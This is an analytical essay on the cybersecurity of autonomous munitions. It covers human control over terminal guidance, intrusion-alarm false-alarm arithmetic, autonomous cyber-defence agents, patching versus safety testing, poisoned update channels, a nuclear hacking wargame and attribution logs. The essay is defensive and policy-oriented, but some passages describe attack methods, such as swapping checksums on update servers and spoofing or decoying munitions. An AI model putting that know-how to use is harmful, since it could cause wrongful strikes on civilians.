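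Supporters of terminal guidance reply that finishing an attack is different from choosing a target. The pilot has seen the tank and decided to destroy it, and the software only steers. The 2023 directive likewise classes terminal guidance as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets the weapon attacks. The pilot also loses control only briefly, for 18 seconds if the drone flies the last 500 metres by itself at 100 km/h.

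The reply is convincing for a drone that keeps a firm lock on one object for a few seconds. But the pilot can no longer abort, and an abort can matter even that late. The officer who steered a guided weapon away from a Serbian church did so three seconds before impact. The software may also lose sight of the tank behind smoke and lock onto something similar on the other side, which would amount to choosing a new target.

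Designers can deal with the second weakness by making the drone break off when it loses its target. But they will be tempted not to, because smoke would then be a cheap defence against every such drone. An army that lets the software look for the same tank again, then for any tank nearby, could move from terminal guidance to target selection without deciding to. Each step would need only a software change on the same computer.

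The argument over human control therefore depends mostly on how long the weapon operates after a person approves the target, and what it may do if it loses that target. A person gives up little control when the weapon steers itself towards a visible tank for eighteen seconds, but nearly all control when it searches for any radar vehicle for two hours after the link is gone.

### What an intrusion alarm is worth

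Software can monitor a weapon for signs of intrusion and raise an alarm. Some programs search for traces of known attacks, so they will miss an attack that a state has kept secret. Others learn the weapon's normal operation and flag anything unusual. These can catch new attacks but give more false alarms, because much of what happens in battle is unusual.

Suppose an enemy has compromised 1 sortie in 1,000. The alarm detects 95 per cent of the compromised sorties and also sounds on 2 per cent of the healthy ones. Out of 100,000 sorties:

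- 100 are compromised, and the alarm sounds on 95 of them.
- 99,900 are healthy, and the alarm sounds on 1,998 of them.

The chance that any given alarm is real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 1998} \approx 4.5\%,$$

or fewer than 1 in 20. The alarm is fairly accurate, but there are so many more healthy sorties that even a small share of them produces most of the alarms. A crew that learns this from experience will start to ignore it, like the operators in GAO's review whose warning light was always red.

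Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. Even if the alarm caught every compromised sortie, about 95 per cent of alarms would still be false. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make about half of all alarms real. If two independent alarms of the original quality had to agree, about 69 per cent of joint alarms would be real, but they would catch only about 90 per cent of compromised sorties. As with paired sensors, the two alarms would need to monitor different things, such as radio traffic and the munition's movement.

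The figure also depends on how common attacks are. If the enemy had compromised 1 sortie in 10, about 84 per cent of the original alarms would be real. The crew doesn't know the true rate, which may jump on the first day of a war. A habit of ignoring alarms that was sensible in peacetime could then become dangerous.

Acting on an alarm that is usually wrong may still be worthwhile if the response does little harm when the alarm is false. Disarming on every alarm would waste about 21 healthy munitions for each compromised one it stopped. An owner might accept that loss near a city but not over an empty sea. When the link is working, a milder first response, such as holding fire while the crew checks, is much less wasteful. An enemy who learns to trigger the alarm from outside can exploit either response, so testers should try to trigger it too.

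According to Sabouri's survey, protections for robots' communications are already used in the field, but defences for their perception and their operators remain largely experimental. Crews may therefore have alarms that reliably detect forged messages well before they have alarms that reliably detect a fake radar vehicle.

### Telling an intrusion from a malfunction

A munition may drift off course because a sensor is faulty or because someone has hacked its computer, and the video or position report may look the same in both cases. The hacker may also have falsified the report, so operators need evidence from outside that computer to tell which has happened.

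The first thing to check is which munitions in the fleet are failing. A fault in one munition suggests a broken part, while faults in every munition in one valley suggest jamming or spoofing. If all the munitions with the same software version fail wherever they are, the cause is probably in the software, but it could be a programmer's mistake or an enemy's code. The timing may help tell these apart. A fault that appears in 40 munitions a minute before an enemy offensive is suspicious, although a mistake in handling dates or heavy traffic could also affect them all at once.

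The crew can also check what software the munition is running. A separate security chip measures the software and signs the result with a key that the main computer can't read, and the ground station compares the result with the approved version. A mismatch is strong evidence of tampering or corruption, but a match doesn't rule out tampering, since an intruder may have changed data in memory without altering the stored program, or may have planted malicious code before the maker approved the software.

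If the munition keeps a log that its main computer can add to but not erase, investigators can examine the log after a flight, but only if they recover the munition. This is a serious drawback of self-destruction, because an owner whose munitions always blow themselves up may never find out why they failed. By examining a sample of munitions that return disarmed, investigators could find a planted flaw before it affects the rest of the fleet.

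None of these checks is likely to identify the cause in the few minutes available during an attack, but the crew can act without knowing it. A munition heading for the wrong valley should lose permission to attack whether the cause is a hacker or a loose wire. The owner needs to know the cause afterward, because a hack may require grounding every munition instead of just the faulty one.

### Software agents that defend the weapon

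A jammed munition has no crew to investigate an alarm, so some researchers want it to carry its own defensive software. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and colleagues in a NATO research group proposed this in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture* (2018). Their agent is a program that runs on a military computer and counters malicious software without waiting for instructions. They expect enemy malware to reach weapon systems and communications to be too poor for people to respond in time.

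The agent repeatedly collects readings from the computer, judges whether something is wrong, compares possible responses, carries one out and learns from the result. On the munition, it might stop a suspicious program, cut off the partition it runs in or restore a clean copy. It could also warn agents on other munitions, if it can reach them.

Testing has so far concentrated on models and simulations. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2022), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, modelled a vehicle whose performance falls under attack by malware and recovers through its defences, which they call "bonware". In a simple version,

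$$\frac{dF}{dt} = B(1-F) - MF,$$

where *F* is performance as a share of normal, *B* is the strength of the defences and *M* the strength of the malware. Performance settles at *B*/(*B* + *M*), so defences twice as strong as the malware would bring the vehicle back to two-thirds of normal. Related Army work began with a tabletop exercise about an imaginary heavy vehicle under cyberattack. The researchers then built a test rig because they needed more realistic data.

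CAGE Challenge 3, a 2022 contest organised by defence researchers from five allied countries, came closer to the munition's situation. Competitors wrote agents to protect a simulated swarm of drones that relayed messages for soldiers. An enemy had already hidden malicious hardware in the drones. The drones carried no weapons, and the simulation left out nearly all the difficulty of flying.

These tests mainly measure whether a system keeps doing its job. That is a reasonable goal for a supply lorry or a radio relay, but it can be the wrong one for an armed munition. An agent may score highly by restoring a munition's ability to attack while the munition's target list is still corrupted. A test for weapons should give credit for stopping safely and count a wrongful attack as far worse than a lost munition.

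The agent also adds risk because it needs wide authority over other programs to repair them, and an intruder who captures it gains the same authority. Giving one program that much authority conflicts with the separation that protected the Little Bird helicopter. Kott and colleagues expected malware to search for the agent and wanted the agent to be hard to find.

False alarms become more serious when software acts on them without human approval. With the alarm in the earlier calculation, the agent would "repair" about 21 healthy munitions for every compromised one, and restarting a flight computer in mid-air may crash the munition. An enemy could also cause the agent to shut down the software it is supposed to protect. Kott and colleagues accepted that an agent might have to delete or quarantine programs, but they would confine such destructive actions to the agent's own computer and subject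 them to rules of engagement.

For a weapon, the safest arrangement is to let the agent add restrictions but not remove them. It could withdraw permission to attack, close a radio channel or ask the firing gate to lock the warhead, but it could not restore that permission, change the target list or unlock the gate. An intruder who took control of the agent could then waste the munition but could not use the agent to make it attack. A commander who wants the munition back in action within seconds would find this agent less useful and may well ask for one that can do more.

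## Does fast security patching conflict with safety testing?

Fast patching does conflict with safety testing. An enemy can exploit a known flaw until engineers patch it, but a rushed patch can change when the weapon fires. The weapon's owner can reduce the conflict by separating the firing logic from code that changes often, and by restricting the weapon's use while engineers test a patch. These measures help much less when the recognition model itself needs changing.

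### The cost of waiting and the cost of hurrying

Suppose engineers find a flaw in the software that reads the radar-hunting munition's radio messages. The enemy may have known about it for some time. Vignard cites an estimate that previously unknown flaws last ten months on average before someone discovers and repairs them. The owner therefore wants to install a patch (a small software change that closes the flaw) within days.

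The patch can affect what the munition hits even though it doesn't change target recognition. If it adds a more thorough check that delays each order by four seconds, an abort sent three seconds before impact, like the one that spared the Serbian church, will take effect too late. Tests of the old software would not have shown this delay.

Suppose an untested patch has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a dangerous fault. Five days of tests on the affected parts cut this to 0.5 per cent, and 30 days of tests on the whole weapon cut it to 0.1 per cent. The table adds the chance that the enemy exploits the flaw before the patch is installed. This example uses invented figures and treats a dangerous fault and an exploited flaw as equally bad.

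| Daily chance that the enemy exploits the flaw | Patch at once | Test for 5 days | Test for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.55% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 26% |

Full testing is best in the first row, which might describe peacetime, and immediate patching is best in the last row, which might describe a war. The owner seldom knows which row applies. Keeping the munitions in the depot during the tests avoids most of the risk of waiting, but a commander in a war may need them that week.

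### What the Pentagon's directive asks for

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires both speed and testing. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Once the weapon has passed its first operational tests, testers must check that any further change has not degraded critical safety features, and they should use automated tools whenever feasible.

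The amount of retesting depends partly on the weapon's operating states, which for the munition might include travelling, searching, attacking and disarmed. The directive's "state transition matrix" records which states can lead to which others, and a change to it may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. A weapon with *n* states has *n*(*n* − 1) possible transitions, so going from five states to six raises the number from 20 to 30. Even a modest security patch could add a state, such as "paused" for when the munition stops searching after receiving a suspicious message. Testers would then need to know whether it can go straight from "paused" to "attacking". The Pentagon's testing office, which lost much of its staff in 2025, decides how much retesting to require.

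A changed weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Officials then review it before formal development and again before fielding. A repair to the radio software would almost certainly not need a new review, but a retrained recognition model might. Because expected countermeasures are among the criteria, the discovery of a new kind of attack could make a repair urgent and also help to trigger a review.

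The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements. The directive also sets no deadline for fixing a known flaw, so programme managers have to decide how quickly to fix it.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, a routine update from the American security company CrowdStrike, meant to help its software detect new methods of attack, crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

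CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The update contained a rule that examined 21, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program looked for the twenty-first, it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

Several checks had missed this. The tool that validated updates also assumed 21 inputs. All 12 of the company's automated test cases accepted any value in the twenty-first field, so the program never had to read it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) adds that four earlier updates of the same kind had worked as expected.

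CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and computers that were offline during that time were unaffected. Withdrawing it did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and at first many had to be repaired by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the company's Windows installations to be back online.

The company already released new versions of its program in stages, starting with its own computers and then some early adopters. It did not stage the July update, which it treated as configuration data instead of code. It now tests such updates on a small group of machines, then releases them to larger and larger groups, pausing after each. If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, provided someone noticed and stopped the release.

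It would be dangerous to test changes to a weapon's data less thoroughly than changes to its code. The munition's recognition threshold, list of target types and model weights are all data, and changing them can affect what it attacks more than most code changes do.

Staged release would probably also work less well for weapons. A computer crash is obvious within minutes, but a munition with a faulty targeting threshold flies normally until it misidentifies a bus as a target. Few munitions fly in peacetime, so the small group updated first could sit in a depot for months without the fault being noticed.

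### Attacks through the update channel

An update system can change the software in every weapon it serves, which makes it an attractive target. In November 2026, an attacker uploaded fake updates to the distribution system of cPGuard, a security program for web servers. According to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026), about 2,950 servers installed them in a little over 70 minutes and ran them with full privileges. The attacker had started probing the company about ten hours before the first fake update. In its initial investigation, the company could not determine how the attacker had obtained the key for uploading updates.

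Another attack that year was harder to notice. Attackers altered files on a backup program's update servers for five to ten minutes at a time, then restored the originals (Help Net Security, *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor*, 2026). The program compared each download with a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, but the attackers had replaced the checksum too. A digital signature made with a key kept off the server would have been harder to forge.

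When investigators checked AOMEI's servers after the first alert, they received only clean files. Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*, report that the attackers attacked at least twice more after the company got its first warning. An army that inspected its update server once a day could easily miss such an attack. Google, which helped investigate, has not linked the attackers to any country.

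The 2025 attack on the servers that distributed Russia's "1001" drone firmware shows that a breach can make an update system unsafe to rely on until the firmware has been checked, even when the firmware appears untouched. Almost 200,000 drones had the firmware by March of that year, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer*. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the developers thought tampering very unlikely but still advised operators to disconnect their terminals. They later checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes, according to an analysis on a Tufts University site.

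A drone may also depend on its maker's servers for more than updates. Kyiv Post reports that a Ukrainian military intelligence operation against Russia's drone-modification software left operators unable to configure their control panels. The claim comes from one side in the war, but the weakness is plausible. A weapon that has passed its tests should be able to work without contacting its update server.

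Cutting a weapon off from updates removes this danger but leaves its existing flaws unfixed. *CVE-2026-78306*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that can disrupt the operator's control, video and flight data while a DJI drone is in the air. It affects 16 models, and only a firmware update from the maker fixes it. An army that refused updates would keep flying drones with a flaw its enemy could read about.

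One compromise is to load updates by cable in the depot, from signed files that a second team has compared with the approved version. If each munition needs ten minutes, one technician would need about 167 working hours to update 1,000 of them. Ten technicians would need about 17 hours each, which is much less than 30 days of testing, so loading by cable is unlikely to be the main delay in the repair.

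### A flaw found while the weapon is out of contact

If someone finds a security flaw in a weapon that is out of contact, none of the responses Vignard raises (a remote patch, a recall or a shutdown) will work until the weapon can receive a message. The owner therefore has to decide before launch how to handle such a flaw.

A munition that flies for two hours will usually finish its flight before engineers have written a patch, so the crew should stop launching more and recall any they can reach. The question is harder for a weapon that stays out for weeks, such as a hypothetical armed underwater drone that surfaces once a week to listen for orders. If someone discovers a flaw at a random moment, the owner will wait three and a half days on average to contact the drone.

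When contact returns, the owner should normally stop the weapon before trying to repair it. A recall or shutdown order leaves the software unchanged, so testers can check it fully before launch. A remote patch changes the software on a weapon that nobody can inspect, and a failed installation could leave it adrift with a live warhead. An enemy with a stolen signing key could also do far more with a weapon that accepts new software by radio than with one that accepts only an order to stop.

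For weapons that may stay silent longer, permission to attack can expire. If the underwater drone disarms unless it receives a signed renewal every ten days, a newly discovered flaw can make its warhead a danger to people for at most ten days, unless the flaw also defeats the timer. An enemy can disarm the drone by jamming the renewals. Most safe fallback behaviours have this kind of drawback, and an owner that won't accept it should keep the deployment short.

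### One program for the whole fleet, or several?

If every munition runs the same software, engineers have to write and test each patch only once, but every munition also has the same flaws. Using different software limits how many munitions one flaw can affect. In the CrowdStrike failure, Mac and Linux computers kept running, so organisations with a mixture of systems still had some working computers.

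Suppose a fleet of 1,000 munitions runs one program, with a 1 per cent chance each year that an enemy exploits a flaw in it and compromises them all. The expected number compromised is 10. If the owner instead uses four different programs on 250 munitions each, and testing effort spread four ways doubles the chance for each program to 2 per cent, the expected number rises:

$$4 \times 250 \times 0.02 = 20.$$

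In this invented example, the chance that some munitions are compromised also rises, from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. But if the flaws are independent, the chance of losing all 1,000 falls from one in 100 to about one in six million. An owner that mainly fears a single catastrophe might accept twice the expected loss in exchange.

Real programs are unlikely to be that independent, because different teams use the same libraries and tend to make mistakes on the same difficult problems. The DJI flaw shows that buying several models from one maker may add little diversity.

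The Pentagon is moving towards common software. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September and makes reusing existing software the default for the department's organisations. The policy saves money and makes it easier to repair a shared component everywhere, but it also lets one flaw reach more weapons.

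Diversity is most valuable in the firing gate. A different team could write the gate's few thousand lines of code for a different type of processor, while the rest of the software stayed the same across the fleet. A flaw in the main computer would then be unlikely to appear in the gate, and the extra testing would be modest.

### Making a change safer to release

Separating firing logic from frequently changed code reduces what testers have to repeat. If a patch to the radio software can't alter the firing gate, testers can concentrate on the radio and the messages it exchanges with the gate. If the gate has been formally verified, the proof also stays valid as long as nobody changes the gate. The Department of War's instruction favours modular designs because they let engineers change and release each component independently.

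The recognition model doesn't fit this arrangement because it is part of the firing logic, but the owner may need to retrain it whenever the enemy adopts a new decoy. The gate can limit a retrained model's attacks to the permitted area and time, but testers still have to check what the model would attack there.

Automated regression tests run the old and new software on the same recorded flights and compare the results. A security patch should normally change no firing decisions. If decisions differ in 12 of 10,000 recorded scenes, engineers can examine those 12 within a day and hold back the patch until they understand them. Retraining a model is supposed to change some decisions, so engineers have to judge whether each change is an improvement, which takes longer. The main weakness of regression tests, as CrowdStrike's 12 test cases show, is that they find faults only in conditions that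 someone thought to include.

A staged release can start with simulated flights, move on to real flights with inert warheads, and then reach a small group of armed munitions. This limits the damage from a malicious update, provided that the attacker doesn't control the system that decides when each stage begins. But the munitions updated last stay vulnerable longest, and an enemy that obtains the patch can compare it with the old software to find the flaw.

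A munition that rejects old software to stop intruders from reinstalling versions with known flaws will also block its owner from rolling back to the previous version. The maker can sign the old version again under a higher version number, but this brings back the flaw that the patch was meant to fix.

While engineers test the patch, the owner's best first step is often to shrink the permitted area, shorten the time window or keep the munitions away from towns. If the munition already supports these limits, they are quicker to check than new software because they can only remove opportunities to attack. Closing the vulnerable radio channel is riskier, since the crew may need it to recall the munitions.

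Sometimes a government can't patch its own weapons. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that the US government often lacks the right to modify its own systems, and that companies control the code in many safety-critical systems. A contract that lets the government patch its own weapons could save more time than faster tests.

### What the Pentagon requires when AI writes the change

AI tools can write a patch much faster than a person can, and the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) notes that they can also write the tests. AI tools make attackers faster too. The company behind cPGuard attributed the ten-hour attack on its systems partly to AI tools, although the published account gives no direct evidence that the attacker used any.

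The September 2026 instruction encourages the use of AI but treats the code it produces as "unverified input". A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions, which would surely include the munition's firing logic and the software that checks its orders. Reviewers must look for safety problems, logical errors and vulnerabilities before the code is merged, and developers remain fully accountable for it. Teams must also record which AI models they used.

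AI-written tests must go through the same review as handwritten code, or a similar one. This is sensible because a model that gets the munition's intended behavior wrong could write both a faulty patch and a test that the patch passes. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake without AI when its validator and the rules it checked were both written for 21 inputs.

The instruction also requires organisations to protect, as critical infrastructure, the automated systems that build and deliver software, and to include attacks on those systems in their security testing. Software must have ways to recover or roll back. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, guidance for military developers, recommends being able to roll back both AI-generated code and the AI model that produced it.

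How much protection human review gives depends on the reviewers. The instruction's approval rule doesn't specify how many people must examine a change, what they must know about the weapon or how long they should take. Organisations can also apply for exceptions to the instruction. Teams at the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, which develops software for the US Navy, reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. This rate suggests that review there is more than a formality, but it doesn't show how many faults remain in the other 30 per cent. Reviewers also examine more than three AI-written changes for each one they keep, so checking a patch may take up the time saved in writing it.

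## Do stronger defences make states more cautious or more willing to rely on these weapons?

Stronger defences probably do both. A state whose weapons are hard to hack has less reason to use them early in a crisis, but more reason to buy many and send them on riskier missions. The evidence is thin, and the best of it comes from a wargame about nuclear weapons. Players in that game were most aggressive when they held a cyber weapon against their rival. Those who knew their own systems were vulnerable mostly held back, though some handed launch decisions to junior commanders or machines.

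### Why a secure weapon can calm a crisis

A secure weapon is less likely to hit something its owner never meant to attack, so a crisis is less likely to become a war by mistake. Security also reduces the pressure to "use it or lose it", because a state that expects its rival to disable its munitions in the first hour of a war may decide to launch them before then.

Suppose the state thinks war will come with probability *p*, and that the enemy would begin by disabling a share *v* of its munitions. Attacking first would save that share. But if war was not coming, attacking first starts one for nothing, at a cost *C*. If the whole fleet is worth *V* in a war, attacking first pays only when

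$$p\,v\,V > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+vV}.$$

Suppose a needless war would be twice as bad as losing the fleet (an invented ratio, and surely too low). If the enemy could disable 80 per cent of the munitions, attacking first becomes the better choice once the state thinks war is more than 71 per cent likely. If the enemy could disable only 10 per cent, that threshold rises to 95 per cent, so the government can wait in more situations. The rival also has less to gain from attacking first.

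Few governments would start a war to save munitions they can replace. The pressure to attack before losing them becomes serious only when a state relies on them so heavily that it could not fight without them.

### The capability/vulnerability paradox

This dependence is central to the capability/vulnerability paradox, which Jacquelyn Schneider described in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016). Schneider, a political scientist and former US Air Force officer, argues that digital technology makes armed forces much more effective but also gives an enemy more to attack. In one of her examples, the SA-3 air-defence missile, the advertised chance of destroying a target rises from 50 per cent with the old analogue radar to between 72 and 99 per cent with a digital upgrade. But an enemy can attack the upgraded radar through its network, and crews trained only on the automated version may lose the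 skill to notice a deception and override the system. In 2007 Israeli aircraft crossed Syria without any response from its air defences, and later reports suggested that Israel may have shut them down with a cyberattack.

According to Schneider, both sides then have a reason to strike first. The weaker state cannot win unless it cripples the stronger one's networks, and the stronger state cannot fight well without those networks. She compares this with Japan's dependence on oil, which weighed heavily in its decision to attack Pearl Harbor after an American embargo. The comparison is loose, since Japan had other reasons for war. Senior US officials also told Congress in 2017 that offensive cyber capabilities could give both sides an incentive to strike first, in testimony quoted in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, a 2019 article in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

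The paradox supports better defences as long as the state does not respond by relying more on the weapons. Suppose better defences halve the chance of a successful attack on a state's autonomous munitions, from 20 to 10 per cent, and the state then raises their share of its striking power from 20 to 60 per cent. Its expected loss grows from 4 to 6 per cent of its striking power, and a successful attack now removes three times as much of that power. Schneider recommends keeping manual methods in use and training without networks, even if this makes the force somewhat less effective.

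In a later article, Schneider says centralisation and dependence on data are the trends most likely to cause instability. *Cyber operations and nuclear stability* argues that highly centralised command nodes make a network efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A single ground station or update server for a whole fleet of munitions would be a tempting target for the same reason.

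The radar-hunting munition fits the paradox only partly, because it needs no network once it is in the air. An enemy who wants to disable many of these munitions at once would probably have to plant a flaw beforehand. The owner might patch that flaw at any time, so the enemy has a reason to use it soon.

### The wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested how people behave under these pressures. Its 580 players formed 115 teams in places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 per cent were American, and 56 per cent were professionals with at least 15 years' experience. Around 15 per cent had expertise in cyber operations, and a similar share had expertise in nuclear weapons.

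Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country facing an equally strong rival. In the first crisis, the rival stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly gave teams one of four combinations of two facts:

- An exploit was a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time.
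- A vulnerability meant that the rival had such a weapon against the team's own nuclear command system.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

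The exploit made teams bolder. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans to attack the rival's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included hacking its command system. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Many players thought hacking was less likely to escalate the crisis, because the rival might not find out who had done it.

Among players who had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. No team cited fear about its own vulnerability in its plan as a reason for using them. This counts against the idea that a vulnerable state will strike first, at least with nuclear weapons.

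Two groups of teams had an exploit, one with secure systems and one with vulnerable systems. In the first crisis, 45 per cent of the secure teams used the exploit, about twice the share among the vulnerable teams. In the second crisis, the vulnerable teams used it slightly more often. Secure teams used nuclear weapons more often, 21 per cent against 11, but if each group had nearly 30 teams, that is about six teams against three and could easily be chance. Security seems to have made teams more willing to attack in a mild crisis, with no clear effect in a severe one.

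Delegation followed a different pattern. Some vulnerable teams let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons or planned to automate the launch, so that a cyberattack could not stop them from retaliating. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the rival had only hacked the command system. The article does not say how many teams made such plans. These plans suggest that weak defences, like strong ones, can lead to delegation. Jamming in Ukraine has similarly pushed both armies towards drones that need no link to an operator.

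### How far a nuclear game applies to conventional weapons

The players' reluctance to use nuclear weapons probably explains much of their restraint. No comparable taboo discourages launching a few hundred munitions at radars, so a vulnerable state might be quicker to use them. But it also has less to lose by waiting, because its survival does not depend on these munitions. The game cannot show which of these opposing effects is stronger.

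The argument about delegation probably carries over better from nuclear weapons to autonomous ones. A cabinet that would let a machine launch nuclear weapons under pressure would presumably find it easier to let a munition select a lorry as its target.

The game also simplified the decision. No opponent reacted to the teams' moves, and the researchers deliberately made the cyber weapons more powerful than real ones are likely to be. Players knew from the briefing whether their systems were vulnerable. A real government rarely knows this, and it may feel secure only because it hasn't noticed an intruder.

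Newer evidence is scarce. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear risk and mentions an Institute for Security and Technology tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command. No comparable experiment on hacking autonomous conventional weapons appears to be public.

### Does confidence lead to wider use?

Suppose hardening cuts the chance of an unintended engagement from 1 in 1,000 flights to 1 in 4,000, and the state responds by launching 6,000 munitions instead of 1,000. The expected number of unintended engagements rises from 1.0 to 1.5, even though each flight is safer. If the extra flights replace artillery fire that would have killed more bystanders, the change may still be worth making. If they are missions that nobody would have attempted before, the extra harm counts against the better defences.

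Stronger defences may also make commanders more confident about dangers that those defences do not address. A verified kernel and strong authentication do not stop the recognition model from mistaking a bus for a radar vehicle. A commander who hears that the munition is "secure" may still approve a larger search area or a longer flight. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* argues more broadly that some new technologies may make decision-makers overconfident and lead them to take greater risks in a crisis.

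There is little direct evidence of how strong this effect is for autonomous weapons. An owner can guard against it by requiring separate evidence about target recognition before using the weapon more widely, and by setting limits on area and flight time before the improved weapon arrives.

### Does hardening just produce better attackers?

Vignard argues that hardened weapons will inevitably lead states to develop more sophisticated intrusions. She thinks this could be destabilising because states share no norms or regulations that would slow such a race.

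However, a race between attackers and defenders can give one side an advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws. They found that rising investment on both sides helps the attacker at first, but the defender once investment is high enough.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A program has ten exploitable flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with the same probability *x*, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, so its chance is

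$$1-\bigl(1-x(1-x)\bigr)^{10}.$$

When *x* is 10 per cent, both sides search badly and the attacker succeeds 61 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, the attacker succeeds 94 per cent of the time, because it finds many flaws and the defender still misses half of them. At 99 per cent, the attacker's success rate falls to about 9 per cent, because almost no flaws are left to exploit.

A munition's main computer may never reach that stage, since every update can add new flaws, but a firing gate with a few thousand lines of code that seldom change might. A state that finds the software too hard to break can instead recruit an insider or build better decoys, so the race would continue by other means. Vignard is probably right that hardening provokes new attacks, but this is a poor reason not to do it, because attacks through insiders and decoys are often slower or harder to repeat across a whole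 fleet.

### Hack, fault or deliberate attack?

Suppose the radar-hunting munition crosses a border and destroys a bus in a neighbouring country. The neighbour has the wreckage and perhaps a radar track of the flight. The owner has the mission file and the ground station's records, but an intruder may have altered them. Neither side can easily tell whether the munition malfunctioned, somebody hacked it, or the owner sent it there on purpose.

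"We were hacked" would be the correct explanation in one of these cases and a convenient excuse in the others. Suppose the neighbour initially puts the chance of a fault at 70 per cent, a deliberate attack at 20 and a hack at 10. It expects an owner to report a real hack every time, to claim one falsely after half of all deliberate attacks, and to do so after one fault in five, to avoid blame. These figures are invented. Once the owner claims a hack, the chance that there was one is

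$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.20\times0.5+0.70\times0.2} \approx 29\%.$$

The chance that the attack was deliberate has also risen to 29 per cent, because an owner that attacked on purpose is more likely to give this explanation than one whose munition malfunctioned. An honest explanation can therefore make the neighbour more suspicious.

The owner may also hide a real hack. Calling it a malfunction may seem safer, because admitting the hack would tell other enemies that the weapon is vulnerable. If the attacker was a third country trying to start a war between the owner and another state, hiding the hack would help it succeed.

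A government may not have time to investigate. Saltini warns that tampering with the AI systems that supply intelligence could make leaders wrongly believe that an attack is imminent. A wrongful strike that coincided with false warnings would be especially hard to recognise as the result of a hack.

### What a tamper-resistant log could prove

A log can narrow the possibilities if nobody can rewrite it after the strike. One method gives each entry a fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

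$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i),$$

where *e* is the entry, *h* the fingerprint and *H* a function that nobody can practically reverse. Changing the fiftieth entry would change every fingerprint after it. But an owner who holds the whole log could recompute them all, so somebody else needs a copy of some fingerprints from before the strike.

Before launch, the owner could send a neutral country a fingerprint of each mission file, marked with the munition's serial number. If the owner mixes a random number into the file first, the fingerprint reveals nothing about the mission. After a wrongful strike, the owner could disclose the file, and anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint. Allowing only one file per munition and flight would stop the owner from registering several and disclosing the one that looked most innocent. Vignard suggests that distributed ledgers, in which many parties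 hold copies of the same record, might help with this kind of verification.

| What the log shows | What this makes unlikely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The software differed from the approved version | An ordinary targeting mistake | Sabotage by an enemy or insider, or a hack staged by the owner |
| A correctly signed order sent the munition there | A forgery by someone without the key | A deliberate attack, a stolen key or a disloyal operator |
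| Software and orders were correct, but the model misidentified the target | A change to the stored software | An honest mistake, a decoy or a poisoned model |

Even this partial evidence could raise the neighbour's estimate of the probability of a hack from 29 to 81 per cent, if the log contained something ten times as likely after a real hack as after a fault or a deliberate attack.

The neighbour would still have to trust the owner's chip, which wrote the log. The explosion may have destroyed the recorder, and if it survived, the neighbour has it and could hide it. A log is therefore most useful when both governments want to avoid a war and need a reason to give their own public.

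### What should a state tell its rivals?

Secrecy about defences slows attackers, and some details, such as keys, known flaws and the exact model that recognises targets, should stay secret whatever the diplomatic benefits of sharing them. Vignard doubts that states or companies would let anyone inspect their code, and notes that inspectors cannot count software as they count missiles. A flaw also loses its value as a weapon once announced, so a state that finds one in a component its rival also uses must choose between making both sides safer and keeping an advantage.

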